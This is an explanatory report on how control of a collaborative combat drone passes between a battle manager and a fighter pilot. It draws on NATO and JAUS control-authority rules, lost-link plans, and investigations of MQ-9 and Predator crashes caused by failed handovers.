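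Other information may not appear on the receiver's screen at all. The draft lets an operator assign the aircraft conditional activities, such as one to begin after waypoint 3 and before waypoint 9. A pilot who takes over at waypoint 2 may inherit an order to switch on the radar a minute later, unless somebody cancels it. The draft also treats the lost-link plan as specific to each type of aircraft, and has the station obtain control before it opens the displays specific to that aircraft. The pilot depends heavily on the spoken briefing for this information. The briefing should also cover which mission software is running.

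### What the MQ-9 has already established

Crews have routinely handed over control of the MQ-9 for years. In what the US Air Force calls remote split operations, a launch and recovery crew near the runway takes off using a direct radio link. A mission crew, often in the United States, then takes over through a satellite link and flies the mission. Afterward, a launch and recovery crew takes back control and lands the drone. The satellite link adds a delay that is tolerable in cruise but makes landing by hand hazardous.

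The MQ-9 carries equipment for both links, so the mission crew can set up its satellite connection while the launch crew is still in control. Both crews work through checklists, and the receiving crew must match its controls to the state of the aircraft. A mismatch between two control consoles caused a similar American drone to crash in 2006.

A CCA should be less vulnerable to a badly placed throttle, since its software handles the engine. But MQ-9 crews have other advantages over a fighter pilot. They usually hand over away from the most dangerous part of the mission, to a crew with the same basic training and a similar station, and neither crew has another aircraft to fly. The MQ-9's record is good evidence that planned handovers between ground crews can become routine, but much weaker evidence about handovers between two cockpits in a fight.

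The Air Force has also found a way to avoid this handover. Newer equipment lets an MQ-9 take off and land automatically while a distant crew supervises it by satellite. When that works, the mission crew can keep control of the aircraft from take-off to landing.

### Civil rules

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil flight, defines a handover as passing piloting control from one remote pilot station to another. Under its guidance, several stations can take turns during a flight, but only one can control the aircraft at any moment. Likewise, only one party can have custody of the aircraft at a time.

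Under US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for small civil drones, two certificated pilots may transfer command during a flight if both can keep the drone in sight and nobody loses control of it. The new pilot has to state clearly that he or she is taking over, and should already know about anything that could affect the flight. For two pilots in one cockpit, the FAA recommends a three-part exchange. The pilot handing over tells the other pilot that he or she has the controls, the other pilot confirms it, and the first pilot repeats the original statement.

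None of this binds a fighter pilot controlling a CCA, because ICAO's founding treaty excludes military aircraft and the FAA guidance covers drones under 55 pounds flown within visual line of sight. The spoken exchange is still worth copying because the receiver must accept control aloud, which gives the first pilot a chance to notice if the second means a different aircraft.

### Release first or acceptance first

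The order of steps 4, 5 and 6 involves a trade-off. If the battle manager releases the CCA before the pilot has accepted it, two people can never be in control at once, but for a moment nobody may be. If the pilot takes control before the battle manager releases it, somebody is always in control, but both may briefly send the aircraft orders.

Under the NATO draft, a station requests control by sending an authorisation request. The request identifies the aircraft, the level sought and whether the station is to control the aircraft or only monitor it. It also states one of four purposes: to relinquish control, request it, override the present controller or find out which aircraft are available. The aircraft's reply repeats what was requested and states what has been granted. The software that sends this reply can run on the aircraft or in a ground module that translates for the aircraft.

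If another station already controls the aircraft, the software must refuse an ordinary request for control. The battle manager therefore has to release control before the aircraft will grant it to the pilot. Step 4 in the list would be a spoken request, followed by an electronic one once the battle manager has done so. In the software, there is a short gap between release and acceptance.

The crews can still agree by voice before anyone touches the controls. The pilot accepts responsibility aloud, the battle manager relinquishes control, and the pilot's station immediately sends its request. This keeps the gap as short as the equipment allows, and the battle manager remains available to take the aircraft back.

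The pilot could instead send an override request once both operators have agreed, and the aircraft would pass directly from one controller to the other with no gap. But crews would then use an emergency command every day. Nobody could tell from a recording of the messages whether the operators had agreed to the handover or one had seized the aircraft, and a mistaken override would look normal to everyone.

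A better solution is a dedicated handover command. The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JAUS), a set of standards for controlling robots and other uncrewed vehicles, has one in an extension to its basic rules. OpenJAUS's *EnhancedAccessControl* describes a queue that would-be controllers join. They can be refused, told to wait, or accepted, in which case the software transfers control. The pilot could join the queue during the briefing, and the battle manager could accept the request at the agreed moment.

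A drone with only one directional antenna has to stop pointing it at the old controller before it can point it at the new one, which leaves a gap during the handover. The draft includes separate messages to coordinate this switch, and the new station can tell the aircraft to wait for them before completing the transfer. No procedure can remove the gap, so the crews can only make sure that it happens somewhere safe.

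### Consent or override

An ordinary handover needs the consent of the person giving up the aircraft, because that person, such as a battle manager, may know that the CCA is about to cross the path of another formation or is halfway through a task that nobody should interrupt. But if the holder is dead, jammed, too busy to answer or making a serious mistake, somebody else must be able to take the aircraft without asking.

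The NATO draft allows any authorised station to take control of the aircraft from the current controller by asserting an override, unless the current controller is asserting one too. This rule does not rank stations by seniority, so a battle manager's override will fail if the pilot has taken the CCA with an override and keeps asserting it. Crews would have to settle the dispute by voice.

JAUS takes the opposite approach and gives each controller a number that represents its authority. According to OpenJAUS's *RequestControl*, a machine under control obeys only its current controller, but a request for control from a higher authority always succeeds. Under the rules in OpenJAUS's *AccessControl*, the software refuses a newcomer whose number is equal to or lower than the current controller's. If it accepts a newcomer with a higher number, it confirms the newcomer's control and notifies the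 previous controller.

Suppose the battle manager has authority 3 and both F-35 pilots have authority 2. The battle manager can take the CCA from the lead pilot at any time, which is useful if the command centre needs it elsewhere. The lead pilot cannot take it back until the battle manager releases it. If the lead pilot is shot down, the second pilot's request for control fails at first, because the two pilots have equal authority and the CCA still has the lead pilot recorded as its controller. Either the battle manager intervenes or the second pilot waits for the lead pilot's control to expire.

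JAUS has a partial remedy when two operators have equal authority. The current controller can change the authority value that another operator must exceed to take control. A lead pilot who wanted to hand over directly could lower this value, if the software accepts the change, and the second pilot's request would then succeed. This method does not work if the lead pilot has been killed.

The JAUS method is more predictable, because everybody can know before take-off who will win control. But the numbers turn a judgement about rank into a fixed rule, which applies even when the senior person knows less about the immediate situation. A planner could reduce this problem by changing the numbers at each stage of the mission. For example, the pilot might rank higher during the search and the battle manager on the way home. The two operators would then have to check each new setting.

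JAUS is also fairly old. SAE International, the engineering body that publishes it, last revised the *JAUS Core Service Set* in August 2010 and reaffirmed it in April 2015. JAUS is a clear example of ranked control, but its inclusion here does not imply that any CCA uses it.

### When no confirmation arrives

A pilot who requests control of a CCA and gets no reply can't tell whether the handover happened. The request may never have reached the aircraft, or the aircraft may have granted it and the reply got lost, in which case the pilot already has custody.

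Sending more messages does not fully solve this. If the pilot acknowledges the aircraft's reply, that acknowledgement can also get lost, and so can the reply to it. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem and have proved that no exchange over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree. The NATO draft's messages travel by a method that does not guarantee delivery, although a sender can ask for an acknowledgement.

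If the operators are unsure which of them has control, both can check with the aircraft, because its software must have a single current controller at any moment. JAUS provides a query for this purpose. In the NATO draft, a station can listen to the authorisation replies that the aircraft sends to other stations, so a battle manager could learn that the pilot's request had succeeded even if the pilot missed the reply.

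A sensible rule for the crews follows from this:

- The pilot repeats the request but sends no new task until a reply arrives.
- The battle manager remains responsible for watching the CCA until the aircraft confirms the transfer and the pilot's test command works.
- If a time agreed in advance runs out, the battle manager asks for the aircraft back, and both treat the handover as having failed.
- If neither of them can reach the CCA, it follows its lost-link plan.

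Under this rule, two people may briefly feel responsible for the same aircraft, which is safer than each thinking the other is responsible.

In JAUS, a pilot who already has control can safely request it again, which just restarts a timer. If the timer expires, it releases the aircraft. A two-second timer could release the aircraft during a short burst of jamming, but with a one-minute timer, a CCA at 450 knots would travel 7.5 nautical miles while waiting for orders from a pilot who may be dead.

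### The test command and the record

A confirmation shows that the aircraft has accepted the pilot as its controller, but not that the pilot's orders produce the right result. The test in step 7 should therefore change something small that the aircraft can report back. Asking for a status report would not be enough, because a station that can only monitor the aircraft may receive one too.

The pilot might test control by raising the CCA's circling pattern by 200 feet, provided that the airspace above is clear. The pilot sends the new height, checks that the aircraft reports the same figure, and watches it climb. This tests the link, the pilot's permission and whether both use the same units. The battle manager is still listening and can help if the CCA begins to descend instead. Switching the lights on and off would be a harmless test over a training range but a foolish one near an enemy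 coast.

The record should state who gave control to whom, which parts of control passed, and when the aircraft granted it. That time may differ by several seconds from when the two operators agreed by voice. The NATO draft expresses times to a thousandth of a second but only recommends that every message carry a time stamp. For a CCA, the time stamp on the authorisation reply ought to be compulsory. If the aircraft hits something during a handover, investigators will need to know whose commands it was following, and the two crews' memories are unlikely to settle the question.

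### QinetiQ's exchange between two helicopters

The best public example of crews passing control of a drone between crewed aircraft comes from Britain. *Live Airborne Exchange of UAS Control* (Simpson, 6 February 2023) reports that QinetiQ, a defence technology company, demonstrated a live handover between operators in two helicopters. QinetiQ described it as a first for Britain and for Europe. The report does not give the date of the flight.

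The Royal Navy lent QinetiQ aircrew from 744 Naval Air Squadron. After a short training programme, the crews used commercial tablets and radios that they could carry on board, so nobody had to rebuild the helicopters' cockpits. They used the tablets to view the situation and give the drone mission instructions. QinetiQ's own software managed the autonomy and the rules for its use. The company simulated the same mission at the same time and planned to compare the two sets of data.

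The demonstration is evidence that military aircrew can pass a drone between two moving aircraft with simple equipment and little training. This matters for CCA because an air force could add such equipment to many of its existing aircraft. But Simpson does not say how long the exchange took, whether one crew released the drone before the other accepted it, or how many attempts they made, and does not mention jamming or any fault. Helicopter crews on a planned demonstration also have more time to look at a tablet than a fighter pilot does with an enemy approaching.

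In a later QinetiQ trial with faster aircraft, a crewed jet flew from Boscombe Down in southern England to a range in the Hebrides, off north-west Scotland, and "rapidly gained control" of a Banshee Jet 80 drone, according to Mackenzie (2024), in *Jet Aircraft Pairs with UAV in UK’s First Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Demonstration*. The drone then carried out its orders automatically at 350 knots, together with several simulated drones. Mackenzie does not identify who had control before the jet took over, so the trial offers little evidence about how one operator hands a drone to another. Built-in safety systems could override the autonomy to keep the Banshee inside its permitted area, and a CCA would need a similar safeguard whenever nobody has custody.

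### Ten seconds at 450 knots

Suppose the battle manager releases the CCA, and it takes ten seconds for the aircraft to grant control to the pilot. At 450 knots it covers 450 nautical miles in an hour, or 3,600 seconds, so in ten seconds it travels:

450 × 10 ÷ 3,600 = 1.25 nautical miles, or about 2.3 kilometres.

Ten seconds is pessimistic for working equipment, but not absurd. The NATO draft allows up to two seconds to handle the request and two more for the reply, and the aircraft flies half a nautical mile in those four seconds. The draft sets no maximum for the exchange between the control station and the module that communicates on the aircraft's behalf. Losing and resending one message could take up the other six seconds.

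Whether 1.25 miles matters depends on where the CCA is going. If it is flying straight at the coast and is five miles from the range of the enemy radar's missiles, it will be in range in 40 seconds, and the gap uses up a quarter of that time. If another aircraft is approaching head-on at the same speed, the two will be 2.5 miles closer by the time the pilot has control.

The pilot also needs time to understand the situation after taking over. If this takes another 20 seconds, the CCA will have flown 3.75 miles since anyone was both able to direct it and giving it full attention. Improving the data link won't reduce the time the pilot needs to understand the situation, but a good briefing from the battle manager beforehand can.

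For these reasons, the battle manager should put the CCA into a circling pattern in clear airspace before starting the exchange. At 450 knots in a 30-degree bank, the aircraft flies a circle with a radius of about five nautical miles and completes it in a little over four minutes. In ten seconds it covers 1.25 nautical miles, which is only about 14 degrees around a path both operators already know. If the pilot never gains control, the CCA will come back to the same point, and the battle manager can try again.

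What the aircraft may do during the gap should be part of its programming, and the crews should know it before take-off:

| Time since release | What the CCA should do |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 seconds | Continue the circle; avoid terrain and other aircraft; stay inside its permitted area; start no new task and release no weapon |
| When it grants control to the pilot | Tell both operators, then continue the circle until the pilot sends an order |
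| 10 seconds, with no new controller | Warn both operators and accept a request from either |
| At a longer limit set before take-off | Begin its lost-link plan |

The ten-second limit is an example. An air force would have to choose the real figures from measured delays, and they would differ between a direct radio link and a satellite link.

A circle is not always possible. If the battle manager's plane comes under attack while the CCA is escorting the F-35s, having the CCA leave them to fly a five-mile circle could be worse than a short gap in control. In that case the CCA should continue its last approved task, holding its position relative to the F-35s, with the same ban on new tasks and weapons. The lead pilot can see the CCA from the cockpit and is close enough to use a direct link, which should make the gap shorter. But the CCA will still spend a few seconds in formation with crewed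 aircraft while no one controls it, so its software must be able to keep its distance without an operator's help.

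## When a handover fails or the link is lost

Suppose the handover off the coast goes wrong after the battle manager has released the CCA and the lead F-35 pilot has requested it. Neither of them can inspect the aircraft's software, so they have to work out the fault from what they notice.

| What the operators notice | What has gone wrong | Sensible first response |
|---|---|---|
| Each is waiting for the other to act, or the CCA refuses orders from both | Nobody has custody | One person, chosen before take-off, requests the aircraft |
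| The CCA keeps leaving the course an operator has just set | Two people believe they have custody | Both stop sending orders and ask the aircraft who controls it |
| The CCA does something odd within seconds of the transfer | The receiver's settings do not match the aircraft's state | Compare the settings before trying to correct the flight path |
| The screen freezes, but orders may still be getting through | The receiver has control without a picture | Stop transmitting, so that the lost-link plan begins |

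The responses in the table are suggestions based on past accidents, not an air force's checklist. The accidents involved older drones, mostly the MQ-9 and its smaller predecessor, the MQ-1 Predator. Crews steer these older drones much more directly than they would a CCA.

### The Nogales crash

In April 2006 US Customs and Border Protection was using an MQ-9, which its manufacturer calls the Predator B, to patrol the Arizona border at night. The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for a camera operator, and either could control the aircraft. On the console controlling the aircraft, the middle position of one lever cut off fuel to the engine, but on the camera console the same position locked the camera's iris. Camera operators usually left the lever in that position.

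According to the *Brief of Accident* (2007) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates civil air accidents, the pilot's screen froze soon after he began a shift at 3 a.m., so he moved to the camera console. Under the checklist, he should have matched the camera console's levers to those on the first console and had a pilot in each seat. He did neither, and later said he had been in a hurry. Control passed at 3:32:57, and an engine-failure warning appeared four seconds later.

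The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but did not know why. The station used the same warning tone for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought they had lost the satellite link. They switched off the ground transmitter to make the aircraft start its lost-link plan, which called for a climb to 15,000 feet. Without an engine it could not climb. To save its battery, the aircraft had also shut down the satellite link, which the automatic restart system needed. An instructor came in and noticed that the levers were set wrongly, but by then the aircraft had dropped below the reach of the ground station's radio. It hit the ground at about 3:50, within 100 yards of a house, and injured nobody.

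The NTSB gave two causes: the pilot did not use the checklist, and no instructor was present, although he was allowed to fly this type only with one there. He had 27 hours on the Predator B and had not completed the training modules on handovers. The board also blamed repeated console failures that nobody had fixed, 16 of which had been logged since the previous December.

At its *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007), the NTSB issued 22 recommendations. It asked for changes to the aircraft to prevent accidental engine shutdowns, and for warnings that told pilots which fault was most urgent. It also wanted a backup pilot nearby, and a way to restart the engine if the link was lost without relying on the short-range radio.

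Matching the levers would have prevented the crash, so the board had good reason to put the checklist first. But when the same lever can control either a camera or the fuel supply, safety depends heavily on a tired or hurried person following the checklist. There had been a warning in July 2004, when the engine of an Altair, a related aircraft, stopped as its crew switched consoles after a malfunction, according to *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006), a review for the FAA. Observers suspected that a fuel switch was in the wrong position. The pilot used his checklist to restart the engine, and the aircraft survived.

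### Other mismatches

Returning an aircraft to its previous operator may not rescue a failed handover, because even a very short time under the wrong settings can do damage that the operator cannot undo. In November 2015, the starter-generator on an MQ-9 broke down about 80 minutes into a flight, and the crew asked a nearby launch and recovery team to take over. According to Air Combat Command, the aircraft stalled as soon as that team had control, because the team had not calibrated its station for this version of the MQ-9. The team returned control to the original crew, but by then all three flight control assemblies had failed, and the crew deliberately crashed the aircraft in an unpopulated area.

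A mismatch can also involve an old command in the software rather than the position of a switch or lever. Williams describes a US Army ground crew that sent an engine-stop command to a damaged Shadow drone. The drone's broken antenna could not receive the command, which stayed active in the ground station's software because it was never acknowledged. When the crew then took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land, that aircraft received the command and crashed. The crew had skipped checklist items, but the display also didn't clearly show that the command was still active.

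In another accident, a maintenance worker switched off the autopilot of an Army Hunter drone and forgot to switch it back on. The pilot beside the runway flew the takeoff by hand, so he did not need it. He then handed the aircraft to a pilot indoors, who normally controlled it through the autopilot and did not notice that it was descending.

Williams found that in most of these mishaps the people receiving the aircraft did not know how it was set up. He proposed "yoked" stations, which would confirm that every setting at the receiving station matched the sending station before control passed. This would probably have prevented the Nogales crash, but it might not have saved the Hunter, because the person handing it over did not know about the fault either. For a CCA, the pilot's tablet should therefore take its settings from the aircraft and show any order still waiting to be sent.

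### The plan that never reached the aircraft

In May 2017 a mission crew passed an MQ-9 to a launch and recovery crew for landing. The transfer went smoothly, but the aircraft crashed more than two and a half hours later because of something the new crew believed it had done. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* describes the accident in detail.

Less than two minutes after taking over, the pilot sent the aircraft a new lost-link plan and announced that he had done so. His display briefly showed that the plan was transmitting, but the aircraft never received it. He then switched off the aircraft's satellite equipment. Crews often did this to free the mission crew for other work, although the checklist did not require it until after landing.

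As the aircraft approached the runway, another MQ-9 on the ground was transmitting at high power and drowned out its signal. The landing crew's screens failed, so they could no longer see what their aircraft was doing. They followed the emergency procedure and switched off their own transmitter to make the aircraft fly its lost-link plan. It had only the mission crew's plan, which sent it away from the airfield with its short-range transmitters off. The mission crew had also not removed waypoints that the aircraft had already passed, so it headed back towards the mission area without enough fuel for the whole route. Nobody could reach it by satellite. It ran out of fuel two hours and 13 minutes after the screens failed, and the loss cost $10.3 million.

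The investigator found that the interference and the missing plan caused the crash, and that the early satellite shutdown and the old waypoints contributed to it. Two fairly direct remedies are to leave the second link on until the aircraft has landed and to delete waypoints once the aircraft has passed them.

This accident shows that the test command described earlier does not check a CCA's lost-link plan. The F-35 pilot can raise the CCA's circle by 200 feet, watch it climb, and still not know what it will do if the link fails. A message that the station has sent the plan does not confirm which plan the aircraft is holding. The aircraft should send back the plan it holds, and the pilot should compare it with the briefing.

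### Control without a picture

A drone uses one link to receive commands and another to send back its position, instrument readings and video. If the return link fails, the operator still controls the aircraft but cannot see it. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) describes a March 2016 case in which a Predator crew's console froze and both links failed at about the same time.

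Twelve minutes later the crew moved control to the second console. The links came back for five to seven seconds, long enough to show the aircraft following its lost-link plan. Both then failed again, and only the command link recovered. The aircraft was now responding to the console's commands, although the crew assumed it was still flying home by itself. The console's throttle lever had previously controlled the camera's zoom and was at idle. The autopilot was set to hold a fixed airspeed, and without power it could do that only by descending. The aircraft probably hit the ground about 15 minutes after the change of console.

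The investigator's main finding was that the crew had no clear indication that their commands were getting through. He also criticised the checklists. One omitted the step of matching the throttles, and neither covered a console freezing and the link failing together. The first step for a lost link was to switch off the command link, which the crew could not do from the frozen console.

The crew was also confused about who was in charge. An instructor had joined without notice shortly before the emergency. The pilot, who had 74 hours on the type, believed that the instructor had taken responsibility for saving the aircraft. The instructor, who had more than 1,000 hours, believed that the pilot was in complete control of the emergency. Neither had handed anything over to the other, so they never had to say aloud who was in charge. A similar misunderstanding could arise between an F-35 pilot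 and a battle manager if the senior of the two begins to offer advice.

A month earlier, another Predator crew had also lost a usable picture after a normal handover, though they still had control. The aircraft never started its lost-link plan and spun into the ground. Air Combat Command's *MQ-1B Accident Investigation Released* attributes the crash to the crew's failure to carry out a checklist procedure.

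### Two people giving orders

The accident record contains less evidence about two operators who both believe they have custody. The nearest case in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) involved a Hunter drone. Its crew started the equipment in the wrong order, and a backup control station interfered with the data link. Williams does not say that two pilots were sending commands, so the case shows only that a backup station can interfere with the link when everyone thinks it is idle.

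He also lists Hunter accidents in which other people in the area overrode the pilot, even though the pilot was supposed to have the final say. Software that accepts only one controller cannot prevent this. If the battle manager radios the F-35 pilot to turn the CCA north while the flight leader is telling the pilot to turn it south, the aircraft will follow whichever order the pilot sends, so the operators need to settle the conflict themselves.

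### How a conventional drone handles a lost link

An MQ-9 starts its lost-link plan only if commands stop reaching it. If the return link fails, the crew sees a frozen or blank screen, but the aircraft keeps flying as normal. Crews sometimes cut the command link on purpose to start the plan, as they did in the May 2017 accident, because an aircraft flying a known plan is safer than one they are commanding without seeing how it responds.

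A CCA could avoid this problem if its operator's station acknowledged its reports. If the acknowledgements stopped while orders kept arriving, that would show that the operator could no longer see what the aircraft was doing. The aircraft could then warn the operator by another route or start its plan.

The NTSB describes how the Predator B of 2006 behaved after it stopped receiving commands:

1. It turned to a preset heading, went to full power and climbed for 51 seconds. It skipped this step if it was already near or above the planned height.
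2. It flew to a point 2.5 nautical miles away along that heading, at the planned height.
3. Once it had reached that point and height, or after 30 minutes, it followed a stored series of positions and heights.
4. If nobody restored the link, it eventually ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route, since it could not land without one.

The crew loaded the plan before each flight and could change it in the air. At Nogales the station's computer held three plans for different areas, and only one could be active at a time. A contractor had chosen the waypoints using a satellite-image website, and the border agency had checked their locations on the same site. Some of the site's images were up to three years old, and neither organisation used another method to confirm that the waypoints avoided populated areas. The NTSB recommended reviewing the routes to reduce the risk to people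 on the ground, and training pilots in what the aircraft would do.

A fixed plan lets other people prepare. Air traffic controllers can clear the airspace, and another crew can wait at the far end of the route. The rules for the border flights required the pilot to tell controllers the lost-link plan, the last known position, the remaining fuel and several other details. On the night of the crash, the pilot did not tell them which plan the aircraft should follow. The controllers expected it to take a route it had used in earlier failures, but it was gliding towards the ground.

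A fixed plan also depends on working equipment and correct data. In January 2016 the flight computer of a Predator reset itself and cut the command link. The U.S. Air Force found that the aircraft then followed a corrupted plan and descended gradually until it hit the ground. In August 2017 another Predator lost its link and did not attempt its plan. Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019) attributes the crash to the lost satellite link, but the U.S. Air Force board identified a failure of the aircraft's primary control module. A third aircraft disappeared two weeks later. Its crew lost the link about 16 hours into the mission and could not restore it, for reasons investigators could not determine, according to Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019).

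### What a CCA could do instead

Mission autonomy gives the aircraft more choices. It can follow its last task, look for another authorised controller, or calculate a new way home around a storm. These choices matter in a war because planners must expect an enemy to interfere with data links. If every CCA turned for home when its link failed, the enemy could force them all out of the fight through interference alone.

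| Option | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the task | Interference alone does not end the mission | Nobody can cancel a task that has become pointless or dangerous |
| Join another controller | A person is soon supervising the aircraft again | That person may be busy or know little about the task |
| Loiter at an agreed place | Others know where to find it, and there is time to repair the link | It uses fuel and may attract attack |
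| Return to base | This gives the best chance of saving the aircraft | The F-35s lose its help, and it has to cross friendly air defences |

The right choice depends on where the aircraft is in the mission. On the flight towards the coast, the CCA has no urgent task and can go home. During the search for the radar, it might join the second F-35, whose pilot already knows the plan. If it is screening the F-35s from enemy fighters, leaving immediately could be the worst option for them, so it should probably continue for a short time. Attacking without a link needs separate rules from continuing to screen or search.

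Loitering requires a fuel limit. Suppose the CCA is 300 nautical miles from base and has fuel for 75 minutes at 450 knots. The trip home takes 40 minutes. If the planners also want 15 minutes in reserve, the aircraft can wait for 20 minutes. A 50-knot headwind adds five minutes to the trip and cuts the wait to 15. Mission autonomy could keep this calculation up to date and reject a route that the aircraft did not have enough fuel to complete, whereas the MQ-9 in the May 2017 accident flew the route it had been given.

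In *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, Penney (2022) called on the US Air Force to plan for CCA that lose communications and to make the links harder to break. Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, a research group linked to the Air & Space Forces Association, also argued that operators need to anticipate how the aircraft will react. Giving the software more freedom could make the aircraft's reactions harder to anticipate.

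A test pilot writes in War on the Rocks that traditional aircraft follow fixed, approved actions after losing contact, so people know in advance what they will do, but an autonomous agent may not follow a script. On one aircraft's first live flight with the autonomy software, the software had to keep the aircraft within an area at a given height and speed. It made an inappropriate turn, and the pilot stepped in with a planned heading, which nobody could do for a CCA that had lost its link.

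A reasonable compromise is to fix the order of the options, the time allowed for each and the boundaries of the airspace, and let the software choose the path within those limits. During the search, for example, the CCA might continue its task for 30 seconds while it tries its other links. It might then offer control to the second F-35 pilot and then to the battle manager. If neither accepts within a minute, it could fly to an agreed waiting area and leave for home when its fuel reaches the limit. The operators would know roughly where and when to look for it, though not its exact track.

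The commander responsible for the mission should choose between these options before take-off, because whether to risk the aircraft or leave the F-35s without it is a decision about the mission. The owning squadron can set the fuel limits and load the plan. The command centre has to agree the route home with air traffic control and the crews of friendly air defences. The F-35 pilots and the battle manager must agree to be listed as possible controllers, since listing them is useless if they don't expect the aircraft. Whoever takes custody during the flight can then select the approved plan for that stage and check that the aircraft has received it.

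### Restoring custody when the link returns

A link can recover at a dangerous moment. In August 2023 an MQ-9 landed normally at Kanoya Air Base in Japan, then lost its link and took off again automatically. Six seconds later the link returned, and control went straight back to the pilot, whose throttle was at ground idle. The aircraft stalled and hit the runway 33 seconds after it had first touched down, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation*. The loss came to $21.5 million.

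Control had returned automatically to someone whose settings suited an aircraft on the ground. If the aircraft had continued its climb until the pilot deliberately took it back, the position of the throttle would not have mattered. The restored link should therefore bring back the picture first, and the operator should take custody much as in any other handover:

1. The CCA continues its lost-link plan and reports its position, fuel, faults and intended route.
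2. The operator deletes any unsent orders from before the failure and updates the station's settings from the aircraft's report.
3. The operator takes control with the usual request and test command, and the aircraft confirms the change to everyone who may be waiting to take over.
4. The operator replaces the lost-link plan with a new task.

This takes longer than automatic recovery. The delay could be harmful if the CCA is about to fly into danger that only the operator knows about, so the previous operator should still be able to send a simple order to turn away or stop a task. The aircraft would use its own flight autonomy to carry out that order, without adopting the operator's old speed or height settings.

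Two pilots may also claim control of the same aircraft. Suppose the lead F-35 pilot loses contact with the CCA, and the second pilot takes it over as planned. A minute later the lead pilot's link recovers. The lead pilot, whose tablet still shows the lead in control, sends the CCA an order.

One solution is for the aircraft to number each grant of control and for every order to carry the number of the sender's grant. If the lead pilot had grant 4 and the second pilot now has grant 5, the aircraft rejects any order marked 4 and replies that the second pilot is in control. The lead pilot can ask for the aircraft back but should not get it automatically, because the second pilot may be halfway through a manoeuvre that depends on the aircraft.

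The lead pilot also needs to know that control has lapsed, even if no message can get through. Timers can help. If the CCA will not accept a new controller until it has received nothing from the lead pilot for 60 seconds, the tablet could show control as lost after 50 seconds without a reply. No one else could then take control while the lead pilot still believed he or she had it.

If the second pilot and the battle manager both request the abandoned aircraft, the list agreed before take-off should decide who gets control. The CCA could wait a few seconds for a request from the person higher on the list, then accept the other person if none arrives. The result stands until the operators change it by voice and an ordinary handover, because a disagreement over who should have the CCA is much less dangerous than both people acting as if they have it.

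### Which causes autonomy removes

Flight autonomy should prevent many of the older types of accident. A fighter pilot's tablet has no fuel lever to leave in the wrong position. In December 2012 an MQ-9 stalled over Nevada because somebody had left the throttle settings wrong when converting the control station from the MQ-1. The U.S. Air Force found that the pilot had skipped the checks that would have revealed this. Software that holds a safe speed by itself keeps that mistake from directly causing a stall. But it cannot correct an out-of-date height on the pilot's tablet.

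It also doesn't change how much attention a handover demands. In June 2016 an MQ-9 pilot concentrated on finishing the handover checklist and missed warnings that the aircraft was slowing towards a stall, according to the U.S. Air Force. A CCA would control its own speed, but an F-35 pilot equally absorbed in a checklist could neglect the crewed aircraft they are flying.

Some failures will coincide with a handover but be unrelated to it. In August 2017 a Predator dived into a field in Turkey after an electrical fault, 27 seconds after a launch crew had handed it over. Air Force Times' *Electrical failure caused Predator's 2017 crash in Turkey* (2019) reports that the new crew lost their video, but the launch crew still had a picture and tried to regain control. They could not save the aircraft, but a previous operator who is still watching might be able to save one with a less serious fault.

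Autonomy helps least when operators are mistaken about who is in charge, and it can hide their mistake. When a crew mishandled the transfer of an older drone, the aircraft often began to stall or descend, which gave them a chance to notice. A CCA that nobody is supervising may keep circling for 20 minutes while the battle manager assumes that the F-35 pilot is watching it and the pilot assumes the opposite. To prevent this, the aircraft could always show the name of its current controller on both operators' screens and ask that person for a reply every few minutes. If none came, it would alert the other operator before low fuel or enemy action required a decision.

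## Directing and supervising the aircraft after taking control

Once the CCA has obeyed the test command, the lead F-35 pilot has to choose its task, set limits on how it carries that out, watch the result and step in if something goes wrong. For the radar hunt, the pilot might order it to search a box 40 by 20 nautical miles, stay between 25,000 and 30,000 feet, and stop after 20 minutes.

The box keeps the CCA away from missiles the crews already know about, the height limit keeps it below the F-35s at 32,000 feet, and the time limit leaves it enough fuel to return. The pilot might also forbid it to switch on its radar, because an enemy could detect the transmission.

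The limits must leave the aircraft enough room to do its task. At 450 knots in a 30-degree bank, the CCA needs about ten nautical miles to turn around, so it could not search a box eight miles wide without leaving it or banking more steeply. Limits can also conflict with the task. If cloud at 20,000 feet blocks the camera's view of the coast from the permitted heights, the software must either search uselessly or descend towards other friendly aircraft. The pilot should therefore say in advance which limits are absolute, such as a height that keeps two aircraft apart, and which can give way, such as a height chosen for a better view.

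If the result is wrong, the pilot can move the box, give the CCA a different task or abort. A small correction is usually better than an abort, because after an abort the aircraft needs a new task.

### From the tablet to the control surfaces

Suppose the pilot wants to move the search box ten miles north. Public accounts of the tests suggest roughly this sequence, although the details differ between aircraft:

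1. The pilot changes the box on a tablet and sends the order.
2. A computer in the fighter passes it to a radio.
3. A data link carries it to the CCA, directly or through a satellite.
4. The CCA checks that the sender has custody and that it can carry out the order.
5. Mission autonomy works out a new track.
6. Flight autonomy follows it.
7. The CCA sends back its position and the state of its task.

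In the F-22, step 2 uses a module called the Government Reference Architecture Compute Environment (GRACE). It is meant to make adding software to the fighter easier, including software for controlling drones, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. The tablet works with the jet's existing mission systems, and its makers intend it to fit other aircraft, according to Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities*.

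An order can go wrong at any of these steps, and the pilot has to work out where from whatever the CCA sends back.

| What the CCA reports | What the pilot can conclude | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It has received the order | The link works in both directions | It may be unable to carry out the order |
| It has accepted the order | The software will attempt the task | The box it received may be the wrong one |
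| The track it plans to fly | Where it will go next | The plan may be a poor one |
| Its position, height and speed | What it is doing now | The pilot may not know why |

The planned track is especially useful because it lets the pilot catch a mistake before the aircraft makes it. A position report shows a wrong turn only after the turn has begun.

### Five control tests

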